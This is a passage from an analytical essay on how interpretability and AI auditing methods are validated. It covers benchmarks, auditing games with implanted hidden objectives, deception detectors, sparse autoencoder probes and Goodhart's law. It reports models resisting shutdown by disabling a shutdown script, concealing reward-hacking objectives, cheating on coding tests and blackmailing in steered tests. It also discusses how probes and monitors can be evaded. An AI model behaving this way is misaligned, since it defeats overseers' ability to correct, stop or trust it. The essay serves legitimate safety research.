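Patching each connection in turn gave the best result of any method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the network with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest its results were inconsistent because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it removes connections one at a time, which can poorly predict the effect of removing many at once.

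Someone choosing a method for GPT-2 by its score on the built network would therefore have rejected the one that did best. The built network may be unlike GPT-2, or D may be misleading because a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses. One built network can't show which explanation is right, especially when random scores came out at 0.44 instead of 0.5. The careful estimate did well in all three columns, which is a better reason to trust it than any single score.

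### Answer keys that may be wrong

The other half of MIB tests whether methods can find a particular quantity inside an ordinary model. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model computes whether to carry a one. They test a proposed location for this quantity by running the model on 17 + 25 and replacing the activations at that location with those from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the location is right, the model should output 32 instead of 42.

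Mueller and colleagues suppose that a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the right answer. On this task, the best method got the predicted output in up to 96 per cent of cases on Google's Gemma 2. On addition, no method did better than 66 per cent on Llama 3.1, and the results for Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may not contain a carry variable. The variable is a guess based on how people add, so a low score could mean that the guess is wrong. A high score can also mislead, because the method that usually does best trains its directions to produce the predicted effect, and such searches can find pathways that are normally dormant.

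Published explanations can also serve as the known answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gathered six circuit analyses by human experts and tried to reproduce them automatically. Their agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, ran experiments on each component and wrote an explanation of its role. A second language model then judged which published explanation the agent's explanation matched. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass. On closer inspection, the researchers also found several reasons to distrust the scores.

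Experts can be wrong about what a model component does. A published analysis describes an attention head in a small Pythia model as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word before the current one. An agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous word received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent graded against the published label would have lost marks for reasonably questioning it.

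The agent may also have already read the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the name-completion circuit, it listed individual heads and their roles without running any experiments. During its analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, so nobody reading its reports would have noticed that it already knew the circuit. On a different task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

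One test of how much the agent relied on memory mixed its experimental results with scrambled copies. Accuracy barely fell until more than 70 per cent of the mixture was scrambled, and then it fell sharply. The sharp fall shows that memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. The steady accuracy before it is harder to interpret, because the agent could have been relying on memory or recovering the pattern through the noise. Completely scrambled results are the most useful control, since any remaining accuracy must come from memory or guesswork.

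Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so grouping heads by job should put interchangeable heads together. They score how well a grouping does this from −1 to 1. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On another task, the experts' groups scored as low as 0.02, so either the grouping or the test is imperfect. The test also doesn't check the description of a group, so a researcher could put the correct heads together and still be wrong about what they do.

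### The auditing game

Language models with an implanted secret are closer to the systems that people worry about. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on invented documents to give it a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score), and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who hadn't been told the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

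Google DeepMind calls this exercise a proxy task that is fundamentally about understanding, and thinks it taught the field something about finding hidden goals. But some solutions amounted to a text search for suspicious training documents, so the exercise is weaker evidence about goals that emerged in some other way.

The game also involved only one model, and the players could not repeat it after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an automated investigator and the single model with 56. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They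 trained the others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour in evaluations, and then told these models that they were PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked. Since a dangerous model might not, Sheshadri and colleagues collected the confessions and trained the models against them, again in two ways. The milder method was to train a model on rewritten replies that revealed nothing, and the stronger method also penalised the original confessions.

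The investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With so many guesses, some will be right by luck. Running the investigator on an unmodified Llama would show how often this happens.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs (%) |
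|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Model continues raw text, from many automatically written prompts | 58.0 |
| Model writes the user's next message, from many such prompts | 53.2 |
| Model continues a reply begun for it, from many such prompts | 51.6 |
| Any of these three, with the investigator writing the prompts itself | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

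None of the three best tools looks inside the model. The tools that do look inside raised success on only one type of model, those trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, where the average rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations with the same milder training, success was about 34 per cent with or without these tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 points.

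SAEs helped little overall, but they made a large difference in one case. A model trained on documents had a bias against regulating AI, and the investigator found it in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With an SAE, the investigator saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. The SAE was a useful source of ideas, but two of the tools that work from prompts alone did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

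A tool could also produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. On a model that cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those faults. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had the plain text-continuation tool, it never used the tool. The presence of a clue in a tool's output is therefore a poor proxy for the tool's usefulness, at least for this investigator, though a more capable one might miss fewer clues.

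The type of training mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points on these hardest models. If Sheshadri and colleagues had built only the easiest models, they would have had good evidence for several tools that fail on the others. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resemble a future model with a goal its developers didn't intend.

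### Traces that training leaves behind

Document-trained models may be easy to audit because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in their activations, a reason that has little to do with their hidden behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, through a model before and after fine-tuning. For the first five words or word fragments of each sample, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences.

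The average differences still revealed the subject of the training. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, translating the difference into words produced "Culinary" and similar terms, and adding it to the activations made the model answer a request for a joke with something like a baking manual. Minder and colleagues repeated this on 33 model organisms, built from seven models in four ways. They then gave the results to an automated investigator, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the organisms, compared with 39 per cent for an investigator with 50 prompts and no access to activations.

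Minder and colleagues treat this result largely as a warning about the models, although it looks like a success for methods that read activations. They found few or no such traces after the broad fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and weaker traces after fine-tuning on a moderately narrow domain. The effect of narrow training was so strong that the investigator did about as well when the comparison also included all the chat training, which should have obscured it.

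They think the models overfit. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the trace with its value from before fine-tuning. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them, Qwen and Llama, also became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The third, Gemma, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but similar replacements along other directions also had this effect.

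The same explanation suggests mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. One unrelated sample for every ten on the subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The drawback was that the models learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Using fewer training examples had the same drawback. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the implanted belief, but they don't claim that this removes every artefact.

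AuditBench fits this account fairly well. Tools that read activations helped most on models trained on documents. Having the model continue raw text also helped most on these models, and succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest type. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 is likely to write a similar document when it continues raw text. Models trained on conversations, with ordinary chat as half of their training data, were harder to audit. Other differences between the two training methods could also explain this, but an auditor who reads training documents leaked by the model is taking much the same shortcut as one who searches the dataset.

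One alternative is to use knowledge that a real model already withholds. Google DeepMind suggests testing elicitation methods by trying to extract harmful knowledge from a model that has learned to refuse requests for it. Researchers can check what they extract, and nobody has to implant it. But a refusal shows that the model is withholding an answer, and a deceptive model would not reveal this.

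### What the builders don't know

In audits like those above, the builders can confirm that the model shows the behaviour to be discovered. A deception detector has to be tested on statements correctly labelled as deceptive or honest, which is harder because the labels depend on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. They want to detect strategic deception, in which the model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

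In one example, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities. The model had to summarise each application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without knowing it was monitored. A detector of strategic deception should flag only the first case.

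Role-play creates similar doubt. In one test from a published honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security incident and has to answer the President's questions about it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and described its ramrod posture and adrenaline. Under the benchmark's rules, this would count as a lie, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, its answer was often an AI safety researcher.

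A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief than that Gemini was lying. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest statement, and a researcher would be wrong to record it as a lie because Gemini gives its real name elsewhere.

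They had hoped fine-tuning would avoid these problems, but they explain why it mostly doesn't. Training a model to say false things doesn't necessarily give it an intention to deceive. A model that learns to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may just have a reflex. Implanting a belief with invented documents and then training the model to lie about it sounds more promising. But researchers have to verify that the model holds the belief, and they can only do so with the methods they would use on any other model. If they also train it never to admit the belief, they lose the easiest way to check.

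Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect more than a model's statements about them. For example, a model with a hidden belief that its user is a woman may give different advice, even if it denies having the belief. Models that take actions, such as editing files or running programs, also offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their statements. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are usually sound for current models, but a detector validated on them may have learned to spot only deception stated explicitly in that reasoning.

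Their argument leaves open the possibility that detectors trained on reflexes or role-play work perfectly well on strategic deception. But nobody can currently test this, and a developer deciding whether to halt a release because of a detector's alarm would want to know that someone had tested the detector on strategic deception.

### From the built model to the real one

Physicists face an extreme version of this problem. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit radiation, but it would be far too faint to measure. Experimenters have instead studied moving fluids that trap sound much as a black hole traps light and that obey equations of the same form. In 2017 the philosophers Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argued that such experiments can confirm claims about black holes if there are independent reasons to think the analogy holds. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich replied that this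 presupposes the analogy. The experiments are evidence about black holes only if black holes obey the same equations, which is part of what anyone who doubts the radiation would want tested.

As with any partly reliable proxy, a successful experiment on the fluid makes the claim about black holes more probable if there is some chance that the two are alike. But no number of fluid experiments can make the likeness itself more probable. Evidence for that has to come from the black hole, or from a theory that covers both.

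Interpretability researchers are in a better position than the physicists. They may not know whether a company's latest model has a hidden goal, but people inside the company can run it, record its activations and compare it with earlier versions. The philosopher Daniel Steel has explained how such partial access can be enough. To justify applying a result from a model to its target, a researcher must know that the two are alike in the relevant respects, but if she knew that much about the target she wouldn't need the model. Steel describes this problem as the "extrapolator's circle". He proposes that she first work out the mechanism in the model, then compare the model and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that affects the result. She can do this without already knowing the answer for the target.

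In half of the runs on one AuditBench model, an SAE helped expose the model's bias against regulating AI. Someone might infer that SAEs would also help expose a similar bias that a real model had picked up during normal training. Several things had to happen for the SAE to help, and researchers can compare the two models on each of them separately.

| Stage | In the built model | In a real model |
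|---|---|---|
| The bias affects activations on general prompts | Likely, since narrow training leaves traces even on unrelated text | Doubtful, since broad chat training leaves few or none |
| The SAE has a feature for the subject | Yes | Likely, if its training text mentions regulation |
| The investigator notices the feature and asks about it | In about half of the runs | Less often, if many other features are as active |
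| The model shows its bias when asked | Yes | Yes, unless it is better at hiding it |

The argument is most likely to fail at the first stage. Researchers can examine that stage in a real model without knowing whether the model is biased, by comparing its activations on unrelated text before and after chat training. Minder and colleagues made that comparison on ordinary models and found little they could interpret in the differences. The SAE result is therefore weak evidence about biases from broad training. Sheshadri and colleagues could strengthen it by rebuilding the model with plenty of unrelated text in its training data, confirming that it is still biased, and testing whether the SAE still helps.

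The conclusion would be different if the worry were that an employee had secretly fine-tuned a finished model on a few thousand documents attacking AI regulation. That training is narrow, so the first stage should work much as it did in the built model, and the same 8 successes in 16 runs would be a fairly good reason to try an SAE.

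## What a failed proxy test shows

Suppose the shop's researcher subtracts her direction and the model apologises to angry customers as often as before. Her hypothesis may be false, or it may be true and another part of the model produces the apologies once the direction is gone. She may also have made a mistake, such as subtracting the direction in the wrong layer. As Duhem's argument implies, the failure counts against the whole group of assumptions behind the test, and she has to work out how much it counts against her hypothesis.

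### The arithmetic of failure

In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, half have a proxy that tracks. The hypothesis H is true for 300 of the researchers, and 60 of their tests fail, 15 with a proxy that tracks and 45 with one that doesn't. Of the other 700 researchers' tests, 420 fail, 315 with a proxy that tracks and 105 with one that doesn't. A researcher who knows only that her test failed should therefore lower the probability of H from 0.30 to 60/480, or about 0.13.

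| Probability that the proxy tracks | Failure if H is true | Failure if H is false | Failure divides the odds of H by | H after failure | Proxy tracks, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 7.0 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |

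If the proxy has an even chance of tracking, failure divides the odds on the hypothesis by 3, whereas success only doubles them. In this example, a proxy that doesn't track still succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so such proxies account for a larger share of successes than of failures. For the same reason, failure raises the probability that the proxy tracks from 0.50 to 0.69.

The asymmetry reverses when a bad proxy is hard to pass. If a proxy that doesn't track succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, success multiplies the odds by 5 and failure divides them by only 1.8. More generally, let s₁ be the probability of success if H is true and s₀ the smaller probability of success if H is false. Success multiplies the odds by s₁/s₀ and failure divides them by (1 − s₀)/(1 − s₁). A little algebra gives

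$$\frac{s_1}{s_0} > \frac{1-s_0}{1-s_1} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad s_1 + s_0 < 1$$

In the example, failure is weaker evidence than success whenever a proxy that doesn't track succeeds less than half the time. This is probably common for claims about methods, because beating a strong baseline is hard even for a good method.

A mistake that makes the test fail whether or not H is true also weakens the evidence from failure, but not from success. Suppose the proxy is certain to track, but there is a one in five chance of such a bug. The probability of success falls from 0.9 to 0.72 if H is true, and from 0.1 to 0.08 if H is false. Success still multiplies the odds of H by 9, but failure now divides them by 3.3 instead of 9.

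### Looking for the cause

The shop's researcher can check for mistakes by running the same code on a case where she knows what should happen. For example, she could subtract a direction that reliably controls the language of the replies. If that has no effect either, the fault is probably in her code or in the strength she chose.

She can check the proxy by trying to lower the apology count another way, such as telling the model not to apologise. If the count doesn't fall, her script may be miscounting apologies. If it does fall, other components could still be making up for the missing direction, so she could look at the later layers. If the apology weakens there at first and other components then restore it, the failed test is weak evidence against her hypothesis. If the later layers process the message the same way with and without the direction, she should give up the hypothesis.

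A researcher should run the same checks when a proxy test succeeds. If she looks for bugs only when she dislikes the result, she will mostly fix the ones that make her hypothesis look wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

The best-documented failures concern SAEs. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can learn weak, coincidental patterns in its training data. A sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE features, is less able to do this. If those features match the concepts relevant to the task, a sparse probe should generalise better to unfamiliar data.

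In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test of this prediction. They trained probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts from users who wanted something harmful. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets than the 4,046 training prompts. They included new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

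They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

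The team then checked whether it had applied the method badly. It had not trained its SAEs on the model's own chat replies, so it trained new ones on chats and fine-tuned some existing ones. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a visible margin. The task therefore could not confirm the prediction, though it could still show that SAEs did worse. SAEs had also helped the ordinary probe. One SAE feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison; otherwise, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned them.

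In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more tasks, using 113 datasets. They included conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage, such as few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For most of these comparisons, they imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and found that adding SAE probes to the choices didn't improve the final result on average. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall than without SAE probes.

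Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that read a whole text instead of only its last word or word fragment. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. But the baselines still read only the end of the text. When they could read all of it too, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

One failure occurred because an SAE feature labeled "living room" represented something narrower than its label suggested. The feature detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes had failed because they relied on irrelevant features. Removing those features raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and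 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost on unfamiliar data.

Another dataset had faulty labels. An SAE feature for ungrammatical English often disagreed with a standard set of grammar labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models judged 25 per cent of the labels to be wrong. The feature did better than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, so scoring it against the original labels had counted correct answers as errors. However, ordinary probes could find the same labelling errors once the researchers thought to look for them.

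### What the failures count against

The DeepMind team decided to put less work into SAEs, though it called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It had also seen other groups get poor results when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge, and SAEs had known faults such as missing concepts. Most of the successes against proper baselines were in niche or contrived settings. The team did not claim that SAEs were useless or that nobody should study them.

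Marks objected to the choice of task. He expected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not give sparse probes much of an advantage. He thought the experiments instead tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He already found the arguments for this hypothesis fairly weak, so we can learn little about SAEs in particular from its failure.

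The arithmetic supports him on sparse probes. Suppose a perfect SAE had a 10 per cent chance of winning this contest and a badly flawed one had a 2 per cent chance. The perfect SAE would lose 90 per cent of the time and the flawed one 98 per cent, so a loss barely changes the odds that an SAE is flawed rather than perfect.

But his objection doesn't apply to another of the team's results. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. If the SAE lost nothing, these probes would perform as well as probes trained on the original activations. Their AUC was about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts. This is better evidence that SAEs don't describe the activations completely than the sparse probes' weaker performance is.

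Nanda replied to Marks that it would not have bothered him if the SAEs had done slightly worse, but a large gap suggests that they missed the right concept. It could also mean that the model has no single concept of harmful intent. A commenter on the post added that the model may have its own notion of harm, slightly different from the one in the benchmark's labels. An SAE feature that captured the model's notion exactly would then score lower on the benchmark, even though it would be the better guide to how the model works. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE probes can predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

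The 113-dataset study used the same layer for every task, which a commenter on its companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, saw as another difficulty. If the relevant concept isn't present as a feature in that layer, a sparse probe has little relevant information to use, while an ordinary probe can combine many weakly related features. Someone who replied agreed in principle but doubted that this would change the result much.

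The original prediction did come true in one case. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information in messages to a company's AI agents. The developers trained the probes on synthetic data, and the SAE probes generalised to real data much better than the others did. This is the work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs underperformed when the data were only in English. The result counts against any claim that SAE probes always generalise worse. But it is only weak support for the general prediction, because it covers one task and Goodfire is an interpretability company reporting on its own product.

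Marks's argument and the Rakuten result both concern tasks where people know what they are looking for. Google DeepMind considers SAEs more useful when people don't know. It cites the features that mark whether a model knows about a person or thing, and the discovery that models plan ahead, which was made with a related method called the cross-layer transcoder. Once researchers have a definite question, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead of using SAEs. The negative results on probes are only weak evidence against using SAEs to explore, because a feature can suggest a good idea without being the best classifier. But the evidence for this use is still mostly individual cases, and in the AuditBench experiments, tools that worked from prompts alone helped more than SAEs.

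### The evidence in 2026

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) gives some reasons to think that better SAEs might do better. Its SAEs explained over 98.8 per cent of the variance in held-out activations, but their errors at the words containing personal information were higher in the deepest layers it examined in Llama and Qwen. An SAE can therefore explain nearly all the variance overall and still do worse at the few words a task depends on.

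*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes also have serious limits. It tests linear probes and SAEs on new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data may pair concept 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. When there are more concepts than dimensions to hold them, both methods fail on the missing combination. The paper recommends fixing the sparse approach instead of abandoning it for linear probes.

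Progress on SAEs had been slow up to 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement on their probing tasks. The SAEBench results also suggest slow progress.

The evidence is fairly strong that existing SAEs do not generally make better classifiers than simple probes. The evidence against using SAEs to generate hypotheses is much weaker, and none of these results can settle how well future designs will work. DeepMind's decision could still be right, because a team choosing where to spend its time needs only to think that other work is more promising.

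### Shutdown resistance

In another experiment that Google DeepMind describes, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal. Before finishing them all, it learns that it will shut down if it asks for the next problem. The terminal contains a shutdown script, which the model can disable. Some models disabled the script even when asked to allow the shutdown.

In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Confusion could therefore explain resistance that looks like self-preservation. If so, a clear statement that shutdown takes priority should end the resistance. When the team added one, Gemini always complied. Researchers can test this hypothesis about how the model reads its instructions in the same way as a hypothesis about which of its parts are responsible.

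A model with a weak drive to survive might also obey a clear order, so Gemini's compliance is not decisive. A further test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the original account of this work, is harder to explain by a weak drive. The researchers removed the conflict between the task and the shutdown by asking for the shutdown only after the task was complete, and the models complied perfectly. A model that wanted to keep running should still have had a reason to resist. The researchers don't rule out self-preservation, but they conclude that the environment has too many confounders to give compelling evidence of it.

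OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when given the clear instruction. Both had disabled the script in earlier tests by Palisade Research, in which the prompt said "please allow yourself to be shut down". TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs and o4-mini in 1. The change in o3 fits the hypothesis well. The change in o4-mini would be weak evidence even if it came from another hundred runs, because a model that resists in 1 per cent of runs has a 37 per cent chance of not resisting in any of 100.

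Palisade then found that some Codex programming models still occasionally resisted with the clearer instruction. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied in every run even with the original request. The published paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the clarity of the instruction matters, but also reports that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

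The later results refute the hypothesis if it was meant to explain all shutdown resistance in this environment, because it is implausible that a model that interferes in 97 per cent of runs after an explicit order is unsure what the order means. If the hypothesis was only that conflicting instructions confused Gemini 2.5 Pro, the behaviour of other companies' models is barely relevant.

### Revising and rescuing a hypothesis

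Someone could still defend the broad claim by saying that the instruction must have been unclear to those models. If the only evidence for this is that the models disobeyed, the defense just rescues the hypothesis, because no result could count against it. It would be a fair revision if the defender measured clarity separately, for instance by asking the models which instruction takes priority, and predicted that the models that resist would answer wrong more often.

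Google DeepMind suggests a different revision: models trained for programming may seek out anything that looks like a coding puzzle, including disabling a script. The team offers this only as speculation, since it can't examine the internals of these closed models, but others could test it by observing the models' behavior. If it's right, Codex models should also tamper with scripts unrelated to shutdown, and should resist less when the shutdown doesn't involve a script they can edit. If they instead wanted to survive, they should leave the unrelated scripts alone and look for another way to stop the shutdown.

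Until somebody runs such tests, people shouldn't be as confident in the revised hypothesis as they were in the original. Suppose a researcher gave a probability of 0.5 to confusion in every model, 0.1 to confusion plus a puzzle habit in coding models, and 0.4 to something else, such as a drive to finish tasks no matter what. If the Codex result was 2, 70 and 60 per cent likely under these hypotheses, their probabilities become 0.03, 0.22 and 0.75. The revised hypothesis has gained 0.12, but "something else" has gained 0.35. If the researcher moved her 0.5 from the original hypothesis to the revised one, she would be ignoring most of the evidence from the failed test.

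The replies about SAEs can be judged in the same way. "The task was unsuitable" would be an ad hoc excuse if SAE supporters said it after every failure. But Marks says he would accept tasks in which a person inspects the features and chooses which ones a classifier may use, as in his SHIFT experiment, which came before these negative results. If SAEs also lose to simple baselines on several such tasks, it will be much harder for him to blame the choice of task.

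## Reusing one proxy and combining several

A benchmark for lie detectors takes months to build but only minutes to run, so a team that has one will probably run it on every new version of its detector and keep whichever version scores best. A high score after fifty versions is weaker evidence that the detector works than the same score on the first version, because the team has been selecting for anything that raises the score, including ways of exploiting flaws in the benchmark.

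### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. He warned in 1975 that statistical patterns are likely to break down when people try to use them for control, a remark quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

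The lie detector that catches only explicit admissions shows how this happens. In an invented example, 19 out of every 20 detector designs respond to deception in general. They score 60 to 90 per cent on a benchmark of explicit admissions, and each design's catch rate for the strategic lies that the team cares about is 20 percentage points below its benchmark score. The other design responds only to admissions. It scores 99 per cent on the benchmark and catches 10 per cent of strategic lies. The team tries some designs at random and keeps the one with the best benchmark score.

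| Designs tried | Chance that the winner detects only admissions (%) | Winner's average benchmark score (%) | Strategic lies the winner catches, on average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 76 | 53 |
| 2 | 10 | 82 | 55 |
| 5 | 23 | 88 | 53 |
| 10 | 40 | 92 | 44 |
| 20 | 64 | 95 | 31 |
| 50 | 92 | 98 | 15 |

A little selection helps, because among ordinary designs a better score means a better detector. With more selection, the score keeps rising but the detector gets worse, even though nobody on the team has cheated and the benchmark is the same in every row.

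Selection doesn't always do this much damage. If the gap between benchmark and target were ordinary noise, with no rare designs that exploit it, the winner's score would exaggerate its quality, but the winner would still tend to be better than the others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap is extremely large. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. The table shows the strong form, since the rare design has a gap of 89 points and the others have 20. A detector that suddenly scores far above its competitors therefore deserves a closer look.

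*Embedded Agency* uses Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four ways in which selecting for a measure can fail to advance the goal. First, the correlation between them may be imperfect, as when a basketball team picks players only by height. Second, selection may push into a range where the correlation no longer holds, as when researchers use a steering vector at ten times the strength they tested. Third, the measure may have no causal effect on the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Fourth, the system being measured may manipulate the measure. The 2022 paper describes its models as too weak to do this and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Interpretability researchers would face this problem if a company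 trained a model against a deception probe and the model learned to deceive in ways that the probe misses.

How much harm selection does also depends on the starting point. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy leaves out some of the things that matter. Suppose a detector has a skill x at catching admissions and a skill y at catching strategic lies, its real value is x + y, and limited resources mean that

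$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

A detector with both skills, x and y, at 3 has a value of 6. If the team maximises x alone, all the resources go to x, which rises to about 4.25 while y drops to 0, so the detector's value falls to about 4.25. The same narrow training slightly improves a detector that starts with both skills at 2, and so a value of 4. Because a flawed benchmark can be useful for the first few months of a project and harmful after that, the change is easy to miss.

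A hypothesis that a researcher fixes in advance and tests once doesn't have this problem. The shop's researcher has it only if she tries thirty combinations of layer and strength and keeps the one that lowers her count of apologies the most. That combination might make the model write "my bad", which her script doesn't recognise as an apology. Choosing a method after seeing the results, even with the task fixed, weakens the evidence in much the same way as choosing a task after seeing them.

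### Leaving the score until the end

Researchers can avoid selecting on a score by not looking at it while they work. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness, prefers roughly this approach. According to Google DeepMind, he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team usually takes an interesting question and tries features, probes and steering on it until they understand what is going on.

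The awareness project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. The steered model blackmailed people more often in the tests. Optimising for that result would have been a mistake, because if the researchers had picked steering vectors because they produced blackmail, a misalignment rate of 8 per cent would mostly have measured how hard they had searched for such vectors.

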